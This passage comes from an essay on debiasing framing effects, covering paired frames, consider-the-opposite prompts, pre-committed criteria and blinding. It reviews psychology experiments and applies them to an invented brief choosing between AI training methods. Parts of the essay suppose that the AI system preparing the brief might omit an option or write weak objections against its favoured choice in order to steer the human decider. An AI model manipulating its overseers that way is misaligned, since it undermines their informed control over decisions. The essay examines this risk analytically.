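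Together with LeBoeuf and Shafir's study, this suggests that the usual form of the remedy, with both frames on a single page, might preserve more of the framing effect than a long delay between them would, while producing a higher consistency rate. After a 50-minute break, many students answered the second version afresh, and the influence of the first frame mostly disappeared from the average. On a single page, people can see that the two answers ought to match, so they match them, and the first frame keeps its influence. This is only a conjecture, because the two experiments differed in many ways and a poster has not been through the checks that a journal article has.

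Lawson and colleagues also found that people who were better at resisting tempting wrong answers on a reasoning test were more consistent, and that this advantage grew when both frames appeared together. Need for cognition showed the same pattern, and the same doubt applies here. They suggest a better test, in which researchers measure people's preferences separately from the framing problems. Researchers could then check whether the second frame helps someone who dislikes risk act on that dislike, or only makes her answers more consistent.

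People can read two descriptions of the same option in close succession and still respond to them differently. Experimenters who give both versions to the same person usually hide the connection with filler questions or a delay, because they assume that anyone who saw the point of the test would answer consistently. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago (2018) tested this assumption in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within-subjects Designs*, with three experiments on attribute framing and risky choice. They found framing effects without any filler or delay, and hiding the connection had no convincing benefit. Lawson's result is compatible with this, since consistency can rise and still be far from complete.

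Aczel and colleagues think their results better fit accounts in which the two versions mean different things to the reader. That is consistent with the work on information leakage, although a reader who sees both descriptions and realises that nobody chose between them should find no hint in the wording.

The brief could include a sentence saying that its two phrases report the same measurement, which might help the reader realise that they are equivalent. Frisch's students mostly agreed that such phrases matched, but she asked them after they had chosen, so their agreement doesn't show that the sentence would have stopped them from reversing their choices.

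### Frames that linger

Even when people take in the second frame, it may not cancel the first. Ledgerwood and Boydstun (2014) told people that 600 lives were at stake and described a set of programmes first by lives lost and then by lives saved. Other people got the descriptions in the opposite order. Attitudes changed less when the description went from negative to positive than when it went from positive to negative. People also took longer to convert a negative description into a positive one than the reverse. Ledgerwood and Boydstun compare this to an old finding that people who think of a box as a container for thumbtacks have trouble seeing that it could serve as a shelf for a candle.

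That experiment concerned a possible loss. Sparks and Ledgerwood (2017), in *When Good Is Stickier Than Bad*, ran five studies to see whether the pattern holds for possible gains too. Their example is a grocery store that either fines shoppers 10 cents for forgetting a bag or gives them a 10-cent discount for bringing one. A writer can describe the fine, a possible loss, by the chance of paying or avoiding it, and the discount, a possible gain, by the chance of getting or missing it. The negative description always lingered more for losses, while the positive description lingered more for gains only in unfamiliar situations.

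These findings seem to conflict with the medical ones. Cancer is clearly a loss, so mortality rates should have dominated when people saw both frames, but the combined descriptions gave results closer to those for survival rates. Differences in design could explain this. Peng and colleagues put both sets of numbers into one text and measured a choice between two treatments, whereas Ledgerwood and Boydstun presented the frames one after the other and measured how far attitudes moved. Sparks and Ledgerwood also note that in the few studies of simultaneous frames, the joint effect differed from the sum of the separate ones. For now, a preparer who includes both frames can't predict which one will dominate and has no basis for promising that the pair is neutral.

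### Competing emphasis frames

The remedy works differently for emphasis frames. A second emphasis frame adds new facts, so the decider has to weigh them rather than just notice that the two frames are equivalent.

Political scientists have studied this most, because voters usually hear both sides of an issue. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 political experiments with 64,083 participants. Frames moved attitudes by d = 0.41, but by only 0.18 in studies where a competing frame was present. On the conversion used earlier, these effects correspond to splits of 59–41 and 54–46. Effects on behaviour were negligible, as in the Cochrane review of health messages. The comparison between 0.41 and 0.18 is only suggestive, because it is between different studies. Amsalem and Zoizner describe the experiments with competition as more realistic, so those experiments may also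 differ from the rest in other ways that weaken framing.

*Political Preference Formation*, James Druckman's 2004 experiment with 580 participants, supports the same conclusion for equivalence frames. Competition between frames, and conversation among people who had seen different ones, often reduced or eliminated the framing effect. Where an effect remained, however, it came with greater confidence in the resulting preference.

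Showing competing frames helps less when one side's frame is weak. Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied this with two issues, how to manage urban growth and whether an extremist group may hold a rally. According to adambrown.info's *chong and druckman framing public opinion in competitive democracies*, a set of reader's notes on their paper, they thought earlier work had exaggerated the importance of framing by showing people a single frame or none. They wrote a strong and a weak frame for each side of each issue and showed people different combinations. Competition changed the influence of frames but did not eliminate it. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people saw it, so repeating a weak argument does little to offset a strong one on the other side.

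Rival political parties each have a reason to find their own strongest argument, but in a prepared decision the preparer writes both sides. A preparer who favours one option can technically satisfy the remedy by pairing a persuasive case for it with a weak case against it. Even an honest preparer who gives both sides equal space may not give them equal weight. In this research, a strong frame also means a persuasive one, which may not be the most relevant.

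### Training A in several frames

In the invented brief, training A lowers a model's rate of deceptive answers from 10% to 2% and raises its needless refusals from 3% to 9%. A preparer following the remedy could write that A is 98% honest, that it is 2% deceptive, that it cuts deception by 8 percentage points, or that it cuts deception by four-fifths. Refusals can also be described in four ways, so a brief with three options would have 24 possible statements. Chao's participants were more confused by four formats than by one, so somebody has to choose a few. If the preparer chooses, she regains much of the influence the remedy was supposed to remove. She might write that A "cuts deception by four-fifths, although some users may find it slightly less obliging", which gives a number for deception but only a vague description of the refusals.

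One fix is to replace the phrases with a plain table of counts. Here is the listed part of the brief, per 1,000 test conversations:

| Option | Deceptive answers | Needless refusals | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 100 | 30 | 870 |
| Training A | 20 | 90 | 890 |
| Training B | 50 | 40 | 910 |
| Training C | 30 | 100 | 870 |

The table shows that A's 98% includes 90 conversations in which the model needlessly refused to help, so only 890 of the 1,000 went well. This is not clear from either phrase about honesty. But the last column is also a frame. It counts everything that went well, which treats a deceptive answer and a needless refusal as equally bad and puts B ahead of A. A decider who thinks a deceptive answer is twice as bad as a needless refusal would still prefer A. Dropping the column removes that nudge but makes the 90 refusals easier to overlook. Every choice of columns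 frames the options somehow, though a decider who can see all the counts can at least apply her own weights to them.

The evidence for tables of this kind is more about understanding than choice. In van de Water's review, two high-quality experiments found that people judged the risk of side effects more accurately from numbers than from words such as "common". Another high-quality study, on graphs, found slightly but not significantly higher accuracy when the labels gave both the number of people affected and the number unaffected. Two more found that people understood graphs better when they had less to take in at once; in one, graphs with two options beat graphs with four. A short table should therefore inform people better than a long one, but these studies don't show that it reduces a framing effect. The best direct evidence is probably Peng's combined description, which was essentially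 a table of counts written as prose. Its results did not clearly fall midway between those of the two frames.

Formal theory might leave the preparer less freedom to choose a flattering layout, because a rule would determine the layout. Leland, Schneider and Wilcox, in *Minimal Frames and Transparent Frames for Risk, Time, and Uncertainty*, define what makes the presentation of a choice transparent, both for choices under risk and for choices over time. They prove that such a presentation is unique and give algorithms for constructing it. Their experiment confirmed most of their predictions about how choices under risk shift when the presentation changes. The rule covers gambles and payments, however, and the choice between A and B depends on two properties with no agreed way to trade one off against the other.

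A table also makes it obvious that A beats C on both counts. This should keep anyone from choosing C, much as everyone chose the better pair of bets when Tversky and Kahneman showed them the combined outcomes. But C is also the decoy for A, so a clear table could make the decider more likely to favor A over B without good reason. And she wouldn't learn about D, the three-month delay that the preparer left out, however the three listed options were described.

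The order of the frames may also matter. Deceptive answers are a loss, so going by Sparks and Ledgerwood's findings, a brief that opens with "2% deceptive" may leave an impression that "98% honest" does not fully correct. The preparer should at least use the same order for every option. If a brief introduces A as "98% honest" and B as "5% deceptive", it still favours A, even if it gives the other frame for each in brackets.

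Randomising the order of the frames makes a long series of decisions fair on average, but someone making a single choice still sees only one order, and chance instead of the preparer determines the bias. LeBoeuf and Shafir randomised order to measure the first frame's influence. Their results give good reason to think that order matters, but not that randomising it makes any individual's choice less dependent on the frame. Randomisation is more useful when several people decide. Half of a committee can read each order, and a split along those lines suggests that the wording partly explains the disagreement. But as the sample-size calculation showed, even a 30-point gap takes about 80 people to detect reliably, so a committee of ten would miss most effects and sometimes see one that isn't there.

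A single decider could instead use the second frame to check herself. She reads the brief in one frame, records a choice, and some time later reads it in the other frame without looking at her first answer. If she switches, her preference between A and B is not settled, and she needs to work out how bad she thinks a deceptive answer is before she signs. LeBoeuf and Shafir's study gives this some support, since 28% of the students changed their answer to the disease problem within the hour. But the check can mislead. In the election problem, 16% of the students switched in the opposite direction to the framing effect, so some switches are noise, and a decider who gives the same answer twice may only be remembering it.

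## Does asking people to consider the opposite help?

A consider-the-opposite prompt changes how the decider searches for reasons, whereas extra frames change the brief. Someone with an early impression tends to look for reasons that fit it and to stop when she has enough. For example, a decider who reads that training A leaves a model "98% honest" may think of the users who can rely on its answers, and then of the complaints the developer will avoid. Both reasons are sensible, but she found them by looking only for points in A's favour. If she then has to write down what is wrong with A, she may notice the users it turns away, whose numbers were already in the brief.

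Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested the remedy in two experiments. In one, people judged new evidence about the death penalty. In the other, they tested a first impression of someone's personality. Some participants were told to consider the opposite, which in the death-penalty experiment meant asking whether they would have rated a study as highly if it had found the opposite. Others worked with materials that made the opposite possibility easy to see. A comparison group was told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the instruction to be fair did.

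This makes sense if most people already think they are being fair, since the instruction then gives them nothing new to do. Warnings seem to fail in a similar way. *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making* (Woodhead, 2006) describes a 1977 experiment on hindsight bias, people's tendency to overestimate how well they could have predicted an answer they already know. Baruch Fischhoff gave people difficult questions with the right answers circled and asked them to respond as if they had not seen the circles. Explaining the bias to them beforehand made no difference. In 1988, however, Hal Arkes and colleagues eliminated the bias among neuropsychologists who knew the correct diagnosis of a case by having them write down one reason for each of three possible diagnoses. The task was specific, and it required them to give reasons for two diagnoses they knew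 were wrong.

### Anchoring is a different bias

Some of the best evidence for asking people to consider the opposite comes from studies of anchoring, in which a number people have just considered pulls their estimate of something else towards it. In a 1974 demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel to produce a number and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% after the wheel gave 10, and 45% after it gave 65. Anchoring adds a number, sometimes a plainly irrelevant one, whereas framing changes how the same facts are described, so a remedy for one may not work for the other.

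Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, attributed anchoring to the thoughts an anchor brings to mind. Someone who considers whether a car is worth a high price thinks of its good points, which are still in mind when they make their own estimate. Listing reasons why the price is wrong also brings the rust and the mileage to mind. In a real-world setting, experts who listed arguments against an anchor gave less anchored estimates. In a second experiment, the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite were additive, which suggests that the opposing reasons push estimates the other way without weakening the anchor's own effect.

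Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020), in *Designing to Debias*, tried a very short version of the prompt on 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom. In one scenario, participants set the maximum number of working days for answering citizens' emails, after considering whether it should be higher or lower than 2 days (for some) or 90 days (for others). In the other, they rated an employee's performance out of 100, with the previous year's rating as the anchor. Some participants first had to write two reasons why the anchor was too low or too high.

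| | Low anchor | High anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to reply, no prompt | 3.7 | 23.7 | 20.0 |
| Days to reply, two reasons | 5.2 | 19.0 | 13.8 |
| Performance rating, no prompt | 69.7 | 88.2 | 18.6 |
| Performance rating, two reasons | 71.7 | 81.6 | 9.8 |

All four averages moved away from the anchor by a statistically significant amount (d = 0.23 to 0.76). The prompt removed about a third of the gap in days and about half of the gap in ratings, which is a good result for a one-minute exercise that needed no training or supervision. But anchoring was still strong, and the scenarios were short and fictional. Nagtegaal and colleagues also suggest that writing reasons down may make people feel accountable, which could have its own effect.

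This prompt is hard to carry over to value choices because it specifies the direction of the error. People who saw 90 days had to explain why 90 was too long, and people who saw 2 days had to explain why 2 was too short. Nagtegaal and colleagues specified the direction because earlier work had found this more effective than asking for reasons in general, and they could do so because they had chosen extreme anchors. When someone weighs deceptive answers against needless refusals, nobody knows in advance in which direction she is wrong, or whether she is wrong at all. Participants may also have inferred the researchers' opinion from the wording, much as people infer a speaker's opinion from the choice of frame, so part of the shift could be a response to that.

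Researchers also disagree about whether anchoring and framing have similar causes. Nagtegaal and colleagues treat anchoring as an association bias, in which some information comes to mind more easily than the rest, and they expect the prompt to work well against biases of that kind. Woodhead follows Arkes in grouping anchoring with framing, as errors that come from people's starting point. If framing errors do arise that way, thinking of more reasons may not be enough, because a reader who measures outcomes from "nobody dies" can think of many arguments about 400 deaths and still measure from there.

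### Listing advantages and disadvantages

The most encouraging result on framing comes from *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making* (Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues, 2008). In the study, 102 undergraduates read three vignettes about choosing a medical treatment, and some of them listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before they chose. A control group showed a framing effect in two of the three vignettes, but the students who made lists showed none in those two.

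The experiment was small for the effect it was meant to detect. If the students were divided evenly by wording and by task, each group had about 25 people, and the estimated effect of the lists on the first-frame gap has a margin of error of nearly 40 percentage points either way. The choice of vignettes also favoured the remedy. The researchers could test it only on vignettes where the control group had shown a framing effect, and in small groups such an effect appears partly by chance. A fresh group would probably have shown a weaker effect on the same vignettes even without the remedy.

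Woodhead's thesis, supervised by one of Almashat's co-authors, used a similar questionnaire and a wider range of people. She asked 63 students and 61 people aged 65 or over to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Each person read either survival or mortality figures, in three formats. The cumulative format gave the number who had died by each date, the interval format gave the number who died between dates, and the third gave life expectancy in years. The control group answered questions about stress, gum disease and fitness, which took similar effort but were unrelated to the choice. The table shows how many percentage points more popular surgery was under the survival wording.

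| Format | Students, control | Students, with lists | Older adults, control | Older adults, with lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 38 | 22 | 0 | 45 |
| Interval | 38 | 17 | 43 | 40 |
| Life expectancy | 6 | 18 | 23 | 17 |

Woodhead concluded that the questionnaire had worked for students, because their gaps in the cumulative and interval formats were significant in the control group but not in the group that made lists. That difference in significance does not show that making lists reduced the gaps. Each gap compares two groups of about 15 people, so the fall from 38 points to 22 has a margin of error of about 47 points. Older adults who made lists had a gap of 45 points in the cumulative format, while those in the control group had none. Across the six comparisons, the average gap was 24 points for the control groups and 26 for the people who made lists. The thesis gives no overall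 support for the remedy, but its samples are too small to rule out a useful effect among students.

### Justifying a choice

In their first study, LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 365 Princeton undergraduates up to seven framing problems, with one version of each, and 173 to 363 students answered each problem. Half of the students had to state their preference and "briefly tell us the rationale" behind it. All seven problems produced clear framing effects. In the disease problem, for example, 28% chose the gamble under the lives-saved wording and 68% under the lives-lost wording.

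If having to justify a choice protected people from framing, the framing effect would have been smaller among students who gave reasons, a difference statisticians call an interaction. LeBoeuf and Shafir tested 28 interactions among wording, justification and the students' enjoyment of effortful thinking. One was significant, about what chance alone would produce. It came from the choice between surgery and radiation, and it was the opposite of what protection would predict, since students who gave reasons showed a strong framing effect while those who gave none showed no significant effect.

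Finding no improvement is convincing only if the study could have detected one. By the formula used earlier, a test with the 331 students who answered the surgery problem could reliably detect a fall of about 29 points in the framing effect, but the whole effect there was only 24 points. The evidence therefore has to come from the seven problems together. If justification abolished framing, several of them would very probably have shown it, but a remedy that removed a quarter of each effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

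Earlier studies of justification are no clearer. In 1991 Paul Miller and Nancy Fagley found a framing effect only among people who had not given a rationale, but LeBoeuf and Shafir point out that several well-known effects did not appear in that experiment even when people gave no rationale. Sieck and Yates (1997) found a smaller framing effect in the disease problem among people who wrote about their choice before making it, but those people had spent 50 minutes on the problem, and an 18-point gap between the frames remained. Expecting to write about the choice later did not reduce the effect, and in a second problem, about scholarships, writing did not reduce it either.

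### How both results can hold

Almashat's lists and LeBoeuf and Shafir's rationales are different tasks, and neither is quite a consider-the-opposite prompt. A student asked for a rationale explains why the option she has in mind is good, which she would have done anyway. A student asked to list the advantages and disadvantages of both treatments has to write something against the one she prefers and something for the other, and she does this before she commits herself. If reasons can reduce framing effects at all, lists are the better way to collect those reasons.

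The weakness of both tasks is that people take their reasons from the description they are given. Someone who reads that 400 people will certainly die under one programme, while 600 may die under the other, can argue against either, but every argument will still be about deaths. Thinking longer gives her more to say about the outcomes as described, but it doesn't change her reference point. LeBoeuf and Shafir, following Tversky and Kahneman, made a similar prediction for anyone who sees only one frame.

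Further analysis of choices between cancer treatments fits this account. In *Decisional strategy determines whether frame influences treatment preferences for medical decisions*, Woodhead, Lynch and Edelstein (2011) sorted people by how they had decided and found framing effects only among those who used a data-driven strategy. Woodhead had noticed in her thesis that older participants often ignored the scenario and mentioned friends or relatives instead, such as "Radiation was very painful for my neighbor." A neighbour's experience is a poor guide to survival rates, but the wording of the brief cannot change it. A prompt that sends people back to the figures could therefore strengthen a frame, which may be why lists were associated with a larger gap among older adults in the cumulative format. This explanation is a guess about a handful of people, and Woodhead suspected that some had not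 followed the instructions.

A prompt could avoid the weakness by asking about the description as well as the option. Lord and colleagues did something similar when they asked people to imagine the same death-penalty study with the result reversed. Here, the question could be "Would you still choose A if the brief had called it 2% deceptive?" That gives the decider a second frame, so it has the same problems as showing two frames together, including people's tendency to repeat their first answer to stay consistent.

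Some people look for evidence against their own views without being prompted, and psychologists measure this habit with questionnaires on actively open-minded thinking. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018) tested whether this habit, or others such as checking a first intuition, protects people from framing. In two experiments, with 190 students and 316 online workers, participants imagined that a $600 investment had gone bad. Some chose between keeping "exactly one-third ($200)" and gambling on keeping everything, while others read the same choice described in terms of losses. No measure of thinking style predicted who chose in line with the frame. This is evidence against the idea that careful people are immune to framing, though a prompt at the moment of choice may do more than a habit reported in a questionnaire.

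### Asking for too many reasons

The prompt can also fail by asking for too many reasons. Nagtegaal and colleagues asked for only two because of a study of hindsight bias, *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002), in which listing two reasons reduced the bias and listing ten did not. People judge a position partly by how easily arguments come to mind, so someone who struggles to reach a tenth objection may decide that there are few good ones and that her first view was right. A preparer who asks for a long list of objections could therefore leave the decider more confident in the option that the wording favoured.

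The right number of reasons to ask for depends on the problem. When Nagtegaal and colleagues tested their scenarios on six academics and public employees, the first two reasons came easily but the third took longer, so the researchers asked for two. Someone choosing among three training methods who listed two advantages and two disadvantages of each would write 12 entries. These might come easily, since each method needs only four, but the exercise would be much longer than the one that reduced anchoring.

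### Counter-arguments from a language model

A language model could remove this difficulty by writing the objections, so that the decider reads ten reasons against training A without struggling to think of any. Mussweiler and colleagues' explanation of anchoring suggests that this could work, because it depends on which facts are in a person's mind, not on who put them there. Lord and colleagues also had some success with materials that made the opposite possibility visible, so people do not always have to find it for themselves.

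Those experiments involved no AI, and a model's help would change the exercise in ways that could matter. When a decider comes up with objections to A herself, struggling to find a tenth suggests to her, fairly or not, that the case against A is weak. If a model can write ten fluent objections to anything, the ease of producing them tells her nothing about A, but she might still take the length of the list as a sign of how bad A is. She also loses the chance to include what only she knows, such as which of the developer's customers would suffer most from needless refusals.

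The objections are also an emphasis frame, since they determine which facts she looks at next. If the system that wrote the brief also writes the objections, it can raise weak ones against the option it favours and strong ones against the others without saying anything false. Giving every option the same number of objections does not prevent this because, as with political frames, one strong objection can outweigh several weak ones. A separate model might do better, but it is unclear how far its errors would overlap with those of the first.

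It might be safer for the decider to write two objections before reading the model's. Her list then records what she thought of without help, so the model's list can show her whether she missed anything important. If the model left out something on her list, she has a reason to be wary of the rest of the brief.

### Arguing against training A

Suppose the decider in the invented example reads that A is "98% honest" and leans towards it. Prompted for two reasons why A might be the wrong choice, she writes that needless refusals would rise from 3% to 9%, and that B would keep them to 4%. Both are good reasons that the phrase "98% honest" had made easy to overlook.

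If she thinks a deceptive answer is twice as bad as a needless refusal, A is still slightly better than B, but writing two arguments against A might persuade her to switch, which would move her away from her own values. The prompt makes her argue against whichever option she already favours. If the brief had led her to favour B first, she would have written arguments against B, chiefly that it leaves more than twice as many deceptive answers as A.

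For this reason, a prompt can shrink the first-frame gap without improving anyone's decision. Take the earlier illustration, in which 70% of one group and 40% of the other chose A, and suppose that a prompt makes a fifth of the people in each group abandon whatever they had leaned towards, at random. The share choosing A becomes 62% in one group and 44% in the other, and the gap falls from 30 points to 18. In general, if a share s of each group switches, then

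new gap = (1 − 2s) × old gap

so random switching by a quarter of the people would halve any framing effect. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the choices with people's separately stated values.

Arguing against every option, as Almashat's students did, is fairer than arguing only against the favourite. The decider would then write that A refuses too often and B deceives too often. This would lead her to ask how much worse one fault is than the other, but wouldn't help her answer. The lists should also help with the decoy, since writing out C's faults may show her that they are no reason to prefer A to B.

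None of this leads her to D, the three-month delay that the system left out, because she is only questioning the option she has chosen, using the figures in front of her. Her objections could even make the omission more misleading, because writing down how much A and C add to needless refusals may strengthen her false impression that a more honest model has to refuse more.

A different prompt, such as "Why might all three of these be wrong?", would bring her closer to finding the missing options. An experienced decider might then ask whether the developer could take more time, because delay is a familiar alternative. She would be much less likely to think of a training method she had never heard of. Even if she did think of delay, she would have to get its figures from the system that had left it out.

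## Does fixing the criteria before seeing the options help?

A decider sets pre-committed criteria before she sees the options, whereas a consider-the-opposite prompt comes after she has begun to favour one. If she has written down her weights before she reads that training A is "98% honest", she already knows how to weigh the other 2% against the refusals that come with training A.

Writing down the criteria before seeing the options could make a difference because experiments suggest that people often decide what they care about while they are judging the options. The experiments also suggest that an early liking for one option changes the standards by which people judge all of them.

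### How a favourite changes the standards

Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001), in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, asked 50 students in Los Angeles general questions, such as how closely the Internet resembles a newspaper and how closely it resembles a telephone system. The students then read a case in which a software company sued an investor for libel over a message he had posted online. The company compared the Internet to a newspaper, which libel law covers, and the investor compared it to a telephone system, which libel law does not cover. The researchers told the students to hold off on a verdict, but when the students rated the arguments again, their ratings had shifted towards consistently favouring one side. The same happened in further experiments in which students only had to memorise or understand the case.

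Psychologists call this movement a coherence shift. The case was finely balanced, with final verdicts split 49% to 51%, yet 93% of the students were at least moderately confident in theirs. In an earlier experiment with the same case, Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon changed one of the 12 arguments to favour one side. This also moved students' views of the other arguments, including some unrelated to it. After the verdict, students had trouble recalling their initial views, so people can't rely on memory to tell whether their standards have moved.

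In related research begun by J. Edward Russo and colleagues, people receive facts about competing options one at a time and rate each fact as it arrives. They rate a new fact more favourably when it concerns the option they already prefer, and often less favourably when it concerns a rival. *Predecisional Information Distortion* (DeKay, 2015) reviews this work. In one study, people who read that two apartments both had "tasteful, newly renovated interiors" still counted the description in favour of the apartment they preferred. Giving people precise numbers or paying them to be accurate does not prevent this distortion.

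The order of the facts therefore has a large effect, even though everyone eventually sees all of them. DeKay reports that leading with facts that favour one option typically changes the share of people who choose it by 20 to 30 percentage points, which is close to the framing effect in the disease problem. Doctors may be an exception, because two studies of medical diagnosis found no advantage for whatever came first. DeKay suspects, though, that they found none because the researchers asked more questions about the later facts.

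A frame could work the same way as an early fact. The phrase "98% honest" gives A a small lead, and the decider then reads the refusal figures already leaning toward A. This is an inference from two separate sets of experiments, but it would explain how a few words at the top of a brief can affect a reader who then studies every number.

Looking for evidence on both sides may not correct for this. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* (Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi, 2013) tested this with purchases such as a digital camera or a stay at a resort hotel. Before choosing, people looked for supporting and opposing reviews about equally, but they judged what they found in a way that favoured the option they were leaning towards. After choosing, they also searched one-sidedly. Other studies have found one-sided searching before a choice as well, so the balance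 may depend on the task. A decider who has read both sides can easily believe that she weighed them fairly. Because her search may become more one-sided once she has chosen, she should ask the preparer for any further information before she signs.

### The weights move too

Committing to criteria in advance requires deciding how much weight to give each one. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) measured how such weights change. They asked 28 students to rate the importance of commute, office, salary and holidays in a job, on a scale from 0 to 8. The students then chose between two offers. One had an 18-minute commute and a private office, but paid $600 less than the industry average and gave little holiday. The other paid $800 more than the average and gave more holiday, but had a 35-minute commute and a cubicle. The students rated the same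 features again just after choosing, and once more a week later.

| Average importance | Before seeing the offers | Just after choosing | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features on which the chosen job was better | 5.7 | 5.9 | 5.16 |
| Features on which the chosen job was worse | 5.7 | 4.57 | 4.75 |

The students came to care less about what their chosen job lacked, but not much more about what it offered. Someone who took the higher salary, for example, decided that a long commute was less important. A week later, about two-thirds of the difference between the two rows had disappeared, and ratings of how desirable each feature was had returned close to their starting level. In a second experiment with 82 students, the change in preferences faded within 15 minutes. The samples were small and the jobs imaginary, but the pattern is consistent with people adjusting their values to get through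 a hard choice and then drifting back.

### The police chief experiments

The best-known test of this remedy is Uhlmann and Cohen's *Constructed Criteria* (2005), which reports three studies in which people considered men and women for jobs stereotypically associated with one sex, such as police chief. Participants redefined the job to require whatever credentials the applicant of the favoured sex happened to have, rather than seeing the men and women as having different strengths. An evaluator who preferred the man could decide that a police chief needs toughness if he was tough, or communication skills if he was a good communicator. When evaluators committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared.

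This is almost exactly the remedy under discussion, and it appears to work completely. But the experiments were small, and a much larger study did not replicate the effect that the commitment removed. *Creative destruction in science* (2020), by Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, reported that study, which reused materials from the original research. Men in the study favoured the female applicants. Women showed some bias in favour of male applicants, but this depended on how the researchers analysed the data. Overall, the applicant's sex did not affect which criteria people considered important.

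Changing attitudes may explain the reversal. People who had taken part in a similar study before, or who strongly rejected sexist beliefs, tended to favour women, so some participants may have recognised the test and tried not to look sexist. As in the original study, people who thought of themselves as especially objective adjusted their hiring criteria to suit one sex, but in 2020 they adjusted them to suit women. This result comes from one subgroup, so it needs confirming. It fits the idea that people bend criteria towards whichever applicant they want, and it suggests that feeling objective doesn't prevent this.

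Tierney and colleagues did not repeat the 2005 experiment in which evaluators committed to criteria in advance. The bias that this commitment removed did not reappear in its original form, so the 2005 result is weak support for the remedy.

### Committing to a standard of evidence

The same paper describes a better test, which Charles Ebersole ran in 2019 with a large sample of parents and people who expected to become parents. Participants read about studies of whether home care or day care is better for children. One research method assigned children to home care or day care at random, and the other matched similar children statistically. Some participants had to state which method they considered more valid before they learned what each study had found.

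Participants who had not committed themselves judged a study by its result, finding fault with its method if it contradicted what they already believed about child care. Participants who had committed themselves did not do this. Ebersole had predicted this difference, which makes it more convincing than a pattern noticed afterwards. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain, because the paper reports in its text that commitment eliminated the bias, but in a summary table only that commitment reduced it.

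Ebersole's experiment concerned a question of fact, and the standard was one for judging evidence. Someone choosing between training methods has to make a different sort of commitment, about how bad deception is. The uncommitted participants were also not obviously unreasonable. A person with good grounds for believing that home care is better has some reason to suspect a study that finds otherwise, and Tierney and colleagues accept that this may be rational. This defense is weaker for a value choice, because learning that A refuses 9% of harmless requests is a reason to like A less, but not to think that refusals matter less.

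These experiments support the claim that fixed criteria limit the influence of an early favourite, but none of them varied the wording of the options, so they didn't test whether fixed criteria also shrink the first-frame gap. DeKay describes an experiment by Kurt Carlson and Lisa Pearo in which people studied detailed descriptions of the options' attributes, and the levels each attribute could take, before they faced the choice. This removed the distortion. The participants didn't have to write down weights, so the protection may come from having considered the attributes calmly, without a favourite in mind.

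### Advisers who chose what to see first

Fixing criteria in advance is one way to form a judgement before something can bias it. Another is blinding, which means withholding the biasing information, either permanently or temporarily. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, studied temporary blinding in experiments with 8,923 people acting as advisers.

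Each adviser recommended one of two products to a client. Product A paid $2 with a 60% chance. Product B paid $2 with either an 80% or a 40% chance, with equal probability, so both products were worth $1.20 on average. The researchers then drew a ball at random from B and showed it to the adviser. By Bayes' rule, a winning ball raises B's expected value to about $1.33, and a losing ball lowers it to $1.00. The adviser also learned which product would earn her a 15-cent commission. If she saw a losing ball but had a commission on B, she could earn 15 cents by recommending B, which cost her client 20 cents on average.

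All advisers saw both pieces of information before making a recommendation. When their interests conflicted with the client's, those who saw the ball first gave more honest advice than those who saw the commission first. When there was no conflict, the order made no difference. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's explanation is that advisers who already know their commission can pay less attention to an unwelcome ball, which is harder to ignore if they have already taken it in.

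The advisers could also choose the order themselves. When the choice was free, 45% of a general sample, and 55% of a sample who said they worked in finance or law, asked to see the ball first. When each order had a price, 30% paid to see the ball first and 41% paid to see the commission first. Some of that 41% may simply have been curious about their pay, but when the researchers reduced the benefit of biased advice, only 13% still asked to see the commission first, which suggests that many had knowingly paid for the chance to be biased.

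The researchers granted advisers their preferred order three times out of four. Among advisers who faced a conflict and got their preferred order, those who had wanted to see the commission first were 19 to 20 percentage points more likely than those who had wanted to see the ball first to recommend the product that paid them. The gap vanished among advisers who did not get their preferred order. So those who had wanted to see the commission first behaved better when they had to see the ball first. A rule that everyone must write criteria before opening a brief could likewise help people who would not do so voluntarily, who probably need it most.

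Saccardo and Serra-Garcia also tested what order people choose when they write that rule for someone else. They asked other participants to set the order in which advisers saw the information, and paid some of them when the client did well and others when the adviser did. Those whose pay depended on the client were more likely to show the ball first. People can evidently predict how the order of information will influence someone else, and many will use this for their own benefit. A preparer who stands to gain from a particular decision should therefore not choose the order in which the decider sees the information.

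In a prepared decision, anything that gives the decider a stake before she reads the evidence, such as a bonus for releasing the model on time, plays the same role as the commission. The preparer's recommendation could have a similar effect, although the experiment did not test this. A cautious procedure would have the decider write her criteria, then read the figures, and only then the recommendation.

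### Scoring the training methods

The invented brief offered three training methods and left out a fourth. To apply the remedy, let w say how bad a needless refusal is compared with a deceptive answer. If a refusal is half as bad, w is 0.5. The decider writes down w before she reads anything, and then gives each option a score:

score = deceptive percentage + w × refusal percentage

Lower scores are better. The score counts the harm in 100 conversations, in units of one deceptive answer.

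| Option | Score | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training A | 2 + 9w | 3.8 | 6.5 | 11 |
| Training B | 5 + 4w | 5.8 | 7 | 9 |
| Training C | 3 + 10w | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Training D (left out) | 4 + 3w | 4.6 | 5.5 | 7 |

A beats B when 2 + 9w is less than 5 + 4w, which is when w is below 0.6, the reciprocal of the five-thirds threshold from earlier sections. A decider who wrote w = 1 should choose B from the three listed options, however attractive "98% honest" sounds, because "98% honest" and "2% deceptive" both enter the formula as 2.

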